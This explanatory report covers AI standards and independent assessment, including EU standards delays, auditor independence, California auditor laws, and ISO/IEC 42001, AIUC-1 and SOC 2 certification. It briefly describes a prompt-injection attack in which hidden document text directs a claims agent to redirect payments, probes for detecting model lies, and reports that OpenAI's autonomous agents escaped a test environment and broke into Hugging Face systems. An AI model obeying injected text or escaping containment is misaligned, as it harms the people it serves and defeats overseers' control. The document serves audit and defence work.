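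In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive result.

If a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish a text with a serious gap that a consumer group had pointed out during the enquiry. If the Commission then listed that text, companies could rely on it until a better version replaced it. The Commission's review may catch the worst cases, but it checks whether the standard matches the law and does not invite further comments.

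Even with these measures, only one of the main standards was ready by late 2026. The letters "prEN" in the table mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and listed in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development; went to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development; went to public enquiry in May 2026 |
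| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development |

The enquiry dates come from CEN and CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*. The catalogue entry gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard, though that date may slip, given the record so far.

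The delay also changed the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the rules on high-risk systems should start when standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The final amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, sets fixed dates instead. It cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

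According to the law firm Cooley, rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The benefits office's model would probably fall under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. If the office puts the model into use after 2 December 2027, the rules apply from the start. If the model is already in use by then, the office, as a public authority, has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A claimant whom the model already scores could therefore wait almost four more years for the Act's protection.

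Fixed dates are easier to plan for than a start that depends on a committee, but the obligations will apply even if the standards aren't ready. A company selling a hiring tool in December 2027 could have a harmonised standard for its procedures but none for bias, and would have to work out for itself what compliance means. The benefits office needn't wait, because it can put a clause like the one above into its next contract.

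### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

The EU's system of harmonised standards developed around products such as toys and machines, whose dangers are mostly physical. A laboratory can measure how much force it takes to pull the eye off a teddy bear. The AI Act uses the same method to protect fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. Critics object that nobody can certify compliance with these rights in advance, because a judge has to decide from the circumstances whether someone has violated them.

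Under EU law on indirect discrimination, a rule that looks neutral but puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose most claimants with irregular earnings are women, and two benefits offices use the same model with the same error rates. One office stops a flagged claimant's payments for three months, while the other keeps paying and asks for a payslip. A court could well rule against the first office and clear the second, because the second has shown that a gentler method works.

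Nobody could tell these offices apart by testing the model. A committee that wrote its standard years earlier could not have judged what was necessary in an office it had never heard of. If the committee tries to settle this with a numerical limit, it also has to choose between conflicting fairness criteria.

Defenders of standards reply that a standard can specify methods and records and leave the judgement to the courts. It could require the office to measure false positive rates for women and men separately, log the reason for every suspension, and record which gentler methods it considered and why it rejected them. If the cleaner sued, she would then have figures to show the disadvantage, and the judge would have evidence about whether the suspension was necessary. Without a standard, the office might never have collected this information.

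JTC 21's own programme partly follows this division. Luxembourg's data sheet lists a planned technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, and technical reports inform readers rather than set requirements. Article 82 of the Act allows authorities to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights, so a presumption of conformity does not fully protect a company.

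The reply is convincing for standards that stick to measurement and record-keeping, but weaker for any that include a pass mark. The full title of the draft on bias includes "concepts, measures and requirements". If the requirements include a maximum gap between groups, companies that stay below it will say that their systems do not discriminate, and many buyers will believe them. The cleaner could still go to court, but most people in her position never sue, so in practice the standard might be the final test of whether a system discriminates. A committee that sets such a limit should state in the standard that meeting the limit does not settle whether a particular use is lawful.

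### Who gets to write it

The more a standard affects people's rights, the more it matters who drafts it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that outsiders could not see what they were doing. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

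The Commission replied that it had no official figures on who the experts work for. The membership list shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients. The complaint was meant to find out whether experts had such ties.

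The number of participants is also a poor measure of influence, because a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting for several years will have more influence than a group that can't. EU grants reduce this advantage but do not remove it. The trade union confederation receives an average of about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including those on AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

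The complainant also suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude all companies that make AI, along with much of the expertise. That is a good reason to let these companies take part, but it does not justify keeping their names secret, because an expert can declare an employer and stay on the committee.

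The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. But the European Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

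The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies more open, and suggested several ways. The decision concerns the Commission's supervision and does not establish that the committee is balanced, which outsiders cannot check until the experts' affiliations are public.

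Participation may widen anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October that the Commission wants to make it easier for smaller firms to take part and to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. These aims may conflict, because unions and consumer groups need time to read a draft and find someone who can respond to it. The October 2025 shortcut saved time partly by postponing their comments until the next version.

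## Choosing an assessor: independence, competence and access

Anyone relying on an assessment should first ask about the assessor's independence, competence and access. The benefits office's contract, for example, requires the vendor to show that its model flags fewer than 10% of correctly paid claimants. A testing company that the vendor picks and pays may want to please the vendor. A university team may have no such motive, but it may not know how to tell a claimant's mistake from one made by the office. Even an independent and expert team will learn little if the vendor shows it only a demonstration.

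### Who picks and pays

An assessor that wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on its client. This conflict of interest is nearly universal. In every market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired its own auditor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside vendors that the companies select.

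Most audit rules let clients choose their assessors and are meant to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. A common rule forbids assessors to audit their own advice. A consultancy that designs a client's appeals procedure in March and audits it in September can't report a serious flaw without admitting that its own work was bad. Other rules limit when assessors can take jobs with their clients. Rotation rules require clients to change assessors every few years so that the two don't get too comfortable with each other, but each new assessor has to learn the system from scratch, and the client still picks the replacement.

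### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water leaving the plant, and sent a report to the state regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could ban those that filed false reports.

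Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Most of the plants were in textiles, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different at 233 plants, which they chose at random from 473. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the 233, the researchers made four changes:

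- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers call these repeat readings *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

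Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

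Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better firms getting the work.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect is partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real.

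The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit.

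The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors would eventually collude with the people checking them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

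### What carries over to AI

Auditor rotation and requalification look weak by themselves. Gujarat had both, and a plant that had to change auditor could hire another lenient one. Anyone writing rules for AI audits should be wary of a scheme that adds these protections but lets the company choose its auditor.

The benefits office could copy most of the design. The ministry that funds it could assign an assessor from an approved list at a fixed fee. A second team could then reinvestigate one in five of the 1,600 sampled claims, or 320, without telling the first team which ones. This is easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because smoke varies from day to day, while the office can keep a copy of the model and rerun exactly the same claims.

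Backchecks work best when there is a right answer. Two competent assessors should agree on whether the office overpaid someone, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a risk assessment was thorough. Random assignment also needs plenty of suitable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and a regulator that picked an assessor at random might send one that lacked the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

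The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut plants down. An honest report on an AI system may change nothing if nobody who receives it has similar power.

AI companies also have influence over assessors that central payment would not remove. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of independence rules, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings for fear of not being invited back. Even an unpaid evaluator could worry about this, because its reputation and future research may depend on access to the company's next model. Better disclosure would not help much with this problem, so the evaluator needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw, or a regulator that decides who gets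 access.

Some AI proposals now include parts of the Gujarat approach. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such verification, describes a policy framework with licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for lenient evaluators. Pooled funding alone would do little to stop this, because a developer that still chose its own evaluator could choose a lenient one.

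### How to tell whether an assessor is competent

In most places anyone can sell AI audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the work fragmented and largely ad hoc. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors under the White House's AI accord, though her company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

A *licence*, like a doctor's, keeps people out of a profession until they have shown that they can do the work. *Registration* may only put a name on a public list, which at least makes it easier to trace someone after a complaint. A *professional code* sets rules of conduct, and its main sanction is usually expulsion. All three can apply to individuals or firms. *Accreditation* applies to the bodies that issue certificates, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets the requirements for those that certify AI management systems.

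### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 to register first with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

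To register, an auditor gives its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services. It must also submit its standard procedure and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. As with a licence, auditors can't practise without registering, but they don't have to pass an exam or hold a qualification, so the state doesn't test their competence first.

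The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills as a group. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer a case to the Attorney General. But someone has to complain, and a company is unlikely to object that its auditor was too lenient. The people affected may never find out, because the law requires the auditor to give its report only to the company it audited.

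Under AB 1405, auditors may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, though a reasonable fee does not count as one. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. They also can't evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.

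That last rule may be hard to apply. The same law requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency they find. If the client follows this advice, next year's audit will partly assess the auditor's own idea. The auditor could say that it only made a suggestion and the client designed the fix, but this is less convincing when the suggestion is more detailed.

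The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The law also lets clients choose their auditors and does not require rotation, although the agency can add further standards. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

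The second law is SB 813. An early version would have protected certified developers in lawsuits, but the final text, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), is much more modest. It requires the Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating auditors as *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, choose suitable metrics, hire people with enough expertise and manage conflicts of interest. Applicants must also disclose the tests and methods they plan to use. These requirements are closer to a test of competence than anything in AB 1405.

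An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an IVO may still want repeat business. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

The current version of SB 813 does not require any company to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Many summaries still describe earlier versions of the bill. Under one version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and under a later one, a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would have overseen the system. Legislators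 dropped the commission, the certification powers and the special protection in lawsuits.

Amendments to SB 813 also narrowed what counts as an audit. An earlier text covered checks on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version, like AB 1405, covers a company's internal controls, processes and systems. An audit could meet this definition without measuring how many people an AI system wrongly flagged.

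The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An independent and highly qualified auditor won't prevent this if the law requires it to check the wrong thing.

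### Britain's slower route

Britain has begun with a professional code and a description of the skills that assessors need. A 2025 policy paper from the British technology department (DSIT), *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent third parties made up a relatively small part of that market. The government considered certifying assurance firms but decided the market was too young. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government did not think anyone could yet write general requirements for such firms' practices and skills.

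In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, took up the work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need from clients. techUK, a trade association, expects these to lead to professional certification. BCS's *AI assurance* says a professional register is the likely way for people to show that they follow the code.

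The worst assessors can ignore a voluntary code, though it could still become important if large buyers refuse to hire anyone who hasn't signed up. But it makes sense to work out which skills matter before licensing assessors, because a licence that rewarded the wrong skills could keep good assessors out and give bad ones a credential.

The benefits office can't wait for either country to finish. It could give each candidate a batch of old claims that experienced investigators have already settled, with the answers removed, and see how many the candidate gets right. This test would be more informative than a 500-word description of the candidate's services, though it would not show whether the candidate is honest.

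### What the assessor gets to see

An assessor can query a system from outside, look at the model's internal workings, or examine the organisation's data, staff and records. In the benefits office, each kind of access would reveal different problems:

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from outside | Submit claims and compare the scores | Whether the vendor gives the assessor the same answers as the office |
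| The model's internals | Examine the calculations behind a score and look for signs of tampering | Whether caseworkers treat a high score as proof |
| Data, staff and records | Check the training labels, interview caseworkers and trace people who lost payments | How the model would treat kinds of claim it has not yet seen |

An assessor does not always need to see a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, making more queries and having more computing capacity. They trained a small neural network, which they call a *probe*, to stand in for the auditor on three audit tasks. They varied the amount of each resource and ran every combination 64 times, so that they could look for combinations that worked equally well, such as few queries with a lot of access and many queries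 with little access.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, meaning the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this task. With larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. Suppose a model flags 20% of group A and 12% of group B. An auditor who tests 50 people from each group will estimate the gap with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect the true gap of 8 points. With 5,000 people from each group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

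The second task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

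The third task was to tell when a large language model was lying. The researchers used four publicly available models and a collection of replies that other researchers had labelled honest or dishonest. Here most of the benefit came from access to a single internal layer. With one layer and 100 examples, the probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with no layers and 3,000 examples. With one layer and 3,000 examples, they scored 0.98.

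But the probes had learned to detect only one kind of lie, in which someone instructs the model to deceive. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some cases more data or deeper access made the results worse, probably because the probes had overfitted to the lies in their training data. An assessor that advertises a score of 0.99 for its lie detector should have to disclose which kinds of lies it tested.

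The results are a good reason not to require the same level of access by law for every audit. They are less useful for deciding exactly how much access to require. The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and many of the charts show the best of the 64 runs, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do worse. Results also differed a lot across the four language models. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another.

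The study also left out staff and records, which an assessor needs to assess the links in the benefits office's chain outside the model. In the experiments, "data" means only a model's responses.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary outside access to copy a model's abilities, extract its training data and bypass its safeguards. Someone who steals the model can do this more easily. Case files from a benefits office also contain private information about claimants, who may not want another organisation to read it.

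Without clear guidance on what to share, companies may err on the side of withholding information, according to *Trusted third party AI assurance*, a summary of the British roadmap by the law firm Burges Salmon. The consortium's map of what assessors need could help, at least where a company is willing to cooperate.

One remedy is to ask only for the access the task requires. If the benefits office wants to know how often the model wrongly flags people with irregular earnings, the vendor can keep the model's internals secret and let the assessor run thousands of queries. If the office suspected the vendor of faking the answers, the assessor would instead need to see inside the model, or to run test claims through the office's live system without telling the vendor which claims were tests.

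Another option is to let assessors work inside the company, where they can see sensitive material without taking it away. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Assessors who work in the company's offices, with its permission, may see more than outsiders but feel less free to criticise it.

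Outside assessors can face tight restrictions. After OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

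Cryptography may eventually make some of this access unnecessary. *Accountable Algorithms* proposed zero-knowledge proofs for checking government decisions, and researchers have adapted them so that a company can prove an audit result without revealing its model or data. Such a proof could show that the vendor's model flagged 8% of the claims in a file, but not that those claims were typical or that the office had correctly decided which ones it had overpaid.

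For most audits, the simplest remedy is to examine confidential records and publish only conclusions, as financial auditors do. This works only if readers can tell what the auditor did not see. AB 1405 sensibly requires auditors to describe any material gaps in their access, but only to the client. SB 813 lets an IVO black out secrets in its annual report, but the IVO must explain why and keep the full text for five years. Neither law assigns an outsider to decide whether a trade secret justifies hiding a finding. For its own contract, the benefits office could name someone to settle these disputes, such as a retired judge who is free to read the whole report.

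## Certifying an organisation or a system

When a benefits office asks a vendor whether its model is safe, the vendor may reply with a certificate. Certificates that look much alike on a sales page can cover different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside body has checked how the company manages its AI, while a certificate for AIUC-1, a newer scheme from an American start-up, means that testers have tried to make a particular AI product misbehave.

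### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. According to CEPA, a think tank, companies that follow the standard have to name who is responsible for their AI, weigh its risks, keep records of what they decide, check how their systems perform and deal with problems as they arise.

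Suppose a company called Fellgate, with offices in Leeds and Pune, sells the benefits office's scoring model under the name ClaimScore. Fellgate first proposes a scope, which could be the whole company or a single office and product. A narrow scope is legitimate and cheaper, but it lets a company leave out its most troublesome work. The certifier then works out how many days the audit needs. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard for certifiers, has a mandatory annex on audit time, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by promising a very quick audit.

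The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. Stage 1 covers the documents and the design of the management system. Fellgate submits its AI policy, its risk assessments, its assessment of how ClaimScore could affect people, and a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls Fellgate applies from the standard's annex and its reasons for leaving out any others. If Fellgate has never considered how a wrongful flag affects a claimant, the auditors can point this out before the more expensive second stage begins.

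In stage 2 the auditors check whether the management system works in practice. They interview staff and compare records with the written procedures. For example, they might pick ten changes to ClaimScore from the past year and ask who approved each one. If nobody approved three of them, the auditors record a *nonconformity*. It is minor if the management system still basically works, and major if the failure casts real doubt on whether Fellgate controls its AI.

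Fellgate has to find the cause and correct it. The certifier can accept a credible plan for a minor nonconformity, but it must verify the correction of a major one before it issues a certificate. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision, so an auditor who has become friendly with Fellgate's staff can't approve the company alone. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

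The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return every year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the management system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. ISO/IEC 42006 also covers what happens when a company stops meeting the requirements, including suspending the certificate, withdrawing it or reducing its scope.

The certifier never has to measure how often ClaimScore is wrong. Suppose Fellgate's own tests show that the model flags 14% of correctly paid claimants with irregular earnings, over the 10% limit in the benefits office's contract. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If Fellgate's managers recorded the figure, considered the consequences and accepted them under those criteria, the auditors may have no nonconformity to report. Hadfield and colleagues saw this weakness in early management standards for AI, which covered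 how a company makes decisions but did not make clear whether it should aim for safety, efficiency or profit.

### Who checks the certifier

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates. In most countries, nothing stops an incompetent certifier from selling certificates. Accreditation is meant to show buyers which certifiers are competent. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or America's ANAB, assesses the certifier against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. The accreditation body typically reads the certifier's files and watches its auditors at work. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as supplementing ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements specific to AI, because auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality.

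Fellgate has to satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, its certifier has to satisfy ISO/IEC 42006, and UKAS checks the certifier. This arrangement is new. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, and UKAS accredited its first certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 only in July 2025, so the earliest accreditations predate the final AI-specific rules for certifiers.

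Accreditation makes a competent audit more likely, but the accreditation body does not retest the client's AI. Fellgate's certifier and UKAS could both do their jobs well without finding out how many honest claimants ClaimScore flags.

Accreditation for one scheme also doesn't carry over to another. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits for AIUC-1 and mentions BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. Those accreditations are evidence that BSI is competent to audit AI management systems, but no national accreditation body accredits auditors for AIUC-1, whose owner approves them itself.

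### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 is for *AI agents*, systems that take actions as well as produce answers. Suppose Fellgate also sells an agent that answers claimants' questions and can update their bank details. A fraudster could upload a document with hidden text telling the agent to send someone else's payments to a new account, a kind of attack called *prompt injection*. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 might check that Fellgate had considered the risk, whereas a tester for AIUC-1 would try the attack.

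The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser writes that it has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

*What is AIUC-1* (Schellman, 2026) sets out the certification procedure. Schellman was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. The client chooses which agents to put forward, and AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests whether the agent leaks data, makes up facts, gives in to prompt injection, uses tools unsafely or produces harmful text. An auditor then examines the evidence. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Schellman (2026) described thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real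 incidents when it announced its role in February, and said that AIUC issues the certificate.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the company's controls are reviewed once a year. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that include outside tests at least every three months for bias, deception, offensive content and high-risk advice. Quarterly testing makes sense for agents because a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time. But if Fellgate updates its agent every month, two of every three versions will reach claimants without going through a quarterly test.

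AIUC's business model is its most controversial feature. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. It also helps clients prepare for certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, but this doesn't make AIUC independent of the improvements it helped design.

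AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. This is a fair point when victims make claims. Suppose AIUC earned £30,000 a year in fees and premiums from a weak agent that did £100,000 of damage, and bore the cost of any claims. It would lose £70,000 if victims claimed for all the damage, but make £20,000 if they claimed for only a tenth of it. The insurance is therefore a better safeguard for a large company that loses data than for a benefits claimant who doesn't know why her payments stopped.

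### Adding a SOC 2 examination

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

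SOC 2 is an examination of a service company's controls. American businesses often require it from software suppliers. An accounting firm checks the controls against the AICPA's criteria. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

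The two parts of the joint certification should complement each other, because Fellgate could pass a check in either part and fail one in the other. A SOC 2 examiner would check whether Fellgate removes former employees' access to claimants' records, and an AIUC-1 tester would check whether a stranger can get the agent to reveal those records.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
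| What the assessor examines | How an organisation manages AI | A particular agent and the controls around it | A service company's general controls |
| How often | Every year, with a fuller audit every three years | Technical tests every quarter, controls every year | Usually every year |
| Who issues the result | A certification body | AIUC | An accounting firm |
| Who earns money | The certifier, and any consultant who helps the client prepare | AIUC, from certification and insurance, and the auditor | The accounting firm |

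The joint scheme gives accounting firms another service to sell and gives AIUC access to their clients. It could also have the same problem as SOC 2. Clients choose their own examiner, and Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The Journal of Accountancy describes the scheme as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027, so it has no track record yet.

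### Reading Fellgate's certificate

Suppose Fellgate sends the benefits office this certificate:

> Fellgate Ltd, Leeds office. The AI management system for the development and support of ClaimScore 3.2 conforms to ISO/IEC 42001:2023. Statement of applicability: version 4. Issued 2 March 2026. Expires 1 March 2029.

The office is about to buy ClaimScore 3.4, which Fellgate's team in Pune trained.

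This certificate is genuine and in date, but it doesn't cover the purchase. The auditors assessed the Leeds office, while the people who chose the training data for version 3.4 work in Pune. If their data contain too many past investigations of people with irregular earnings, nobody has checked the process that allowed it. Fellgate could ask the certifier to extend the scope to Pune and to later versions, which would mean more auditing.

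The words "development and support" also leave out how customers use the model. If a caseworker at the benefits office treats a high score as proof of overpayment, Fellgate's certificate would not cover that mistake, even if its scope included every Fellgate product.

The office should ask for version 4 of the statement of applicability, because the certificate doesn't show which controls Fellgate left out. It should also look for an accreditation mark, which is missing here, and ask the certifier whether the certificate is still in force, since a PDF looks the same after a suspension. Public registers can also help. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) keeps one that accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and, since June, has let companies already on it display AIUC-1 certification.

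Zeltser recommends that buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. If the stated scope is just "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use. The buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

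Even with a suitable scope, neither certificate answers most of the benefits office's questions about errors and harm:

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have a working process for dealing with AI risks? | Yes, within the scope and as far as the auditors' samples show | Yes, for the controls around the certified agent |
| Does the product withstand attacks? | Not established | Established only for the kinds of attack in the tests |
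| How often is it wrong in ordinary use? | Not established | Not established, because the test cases are deliberately hostile |
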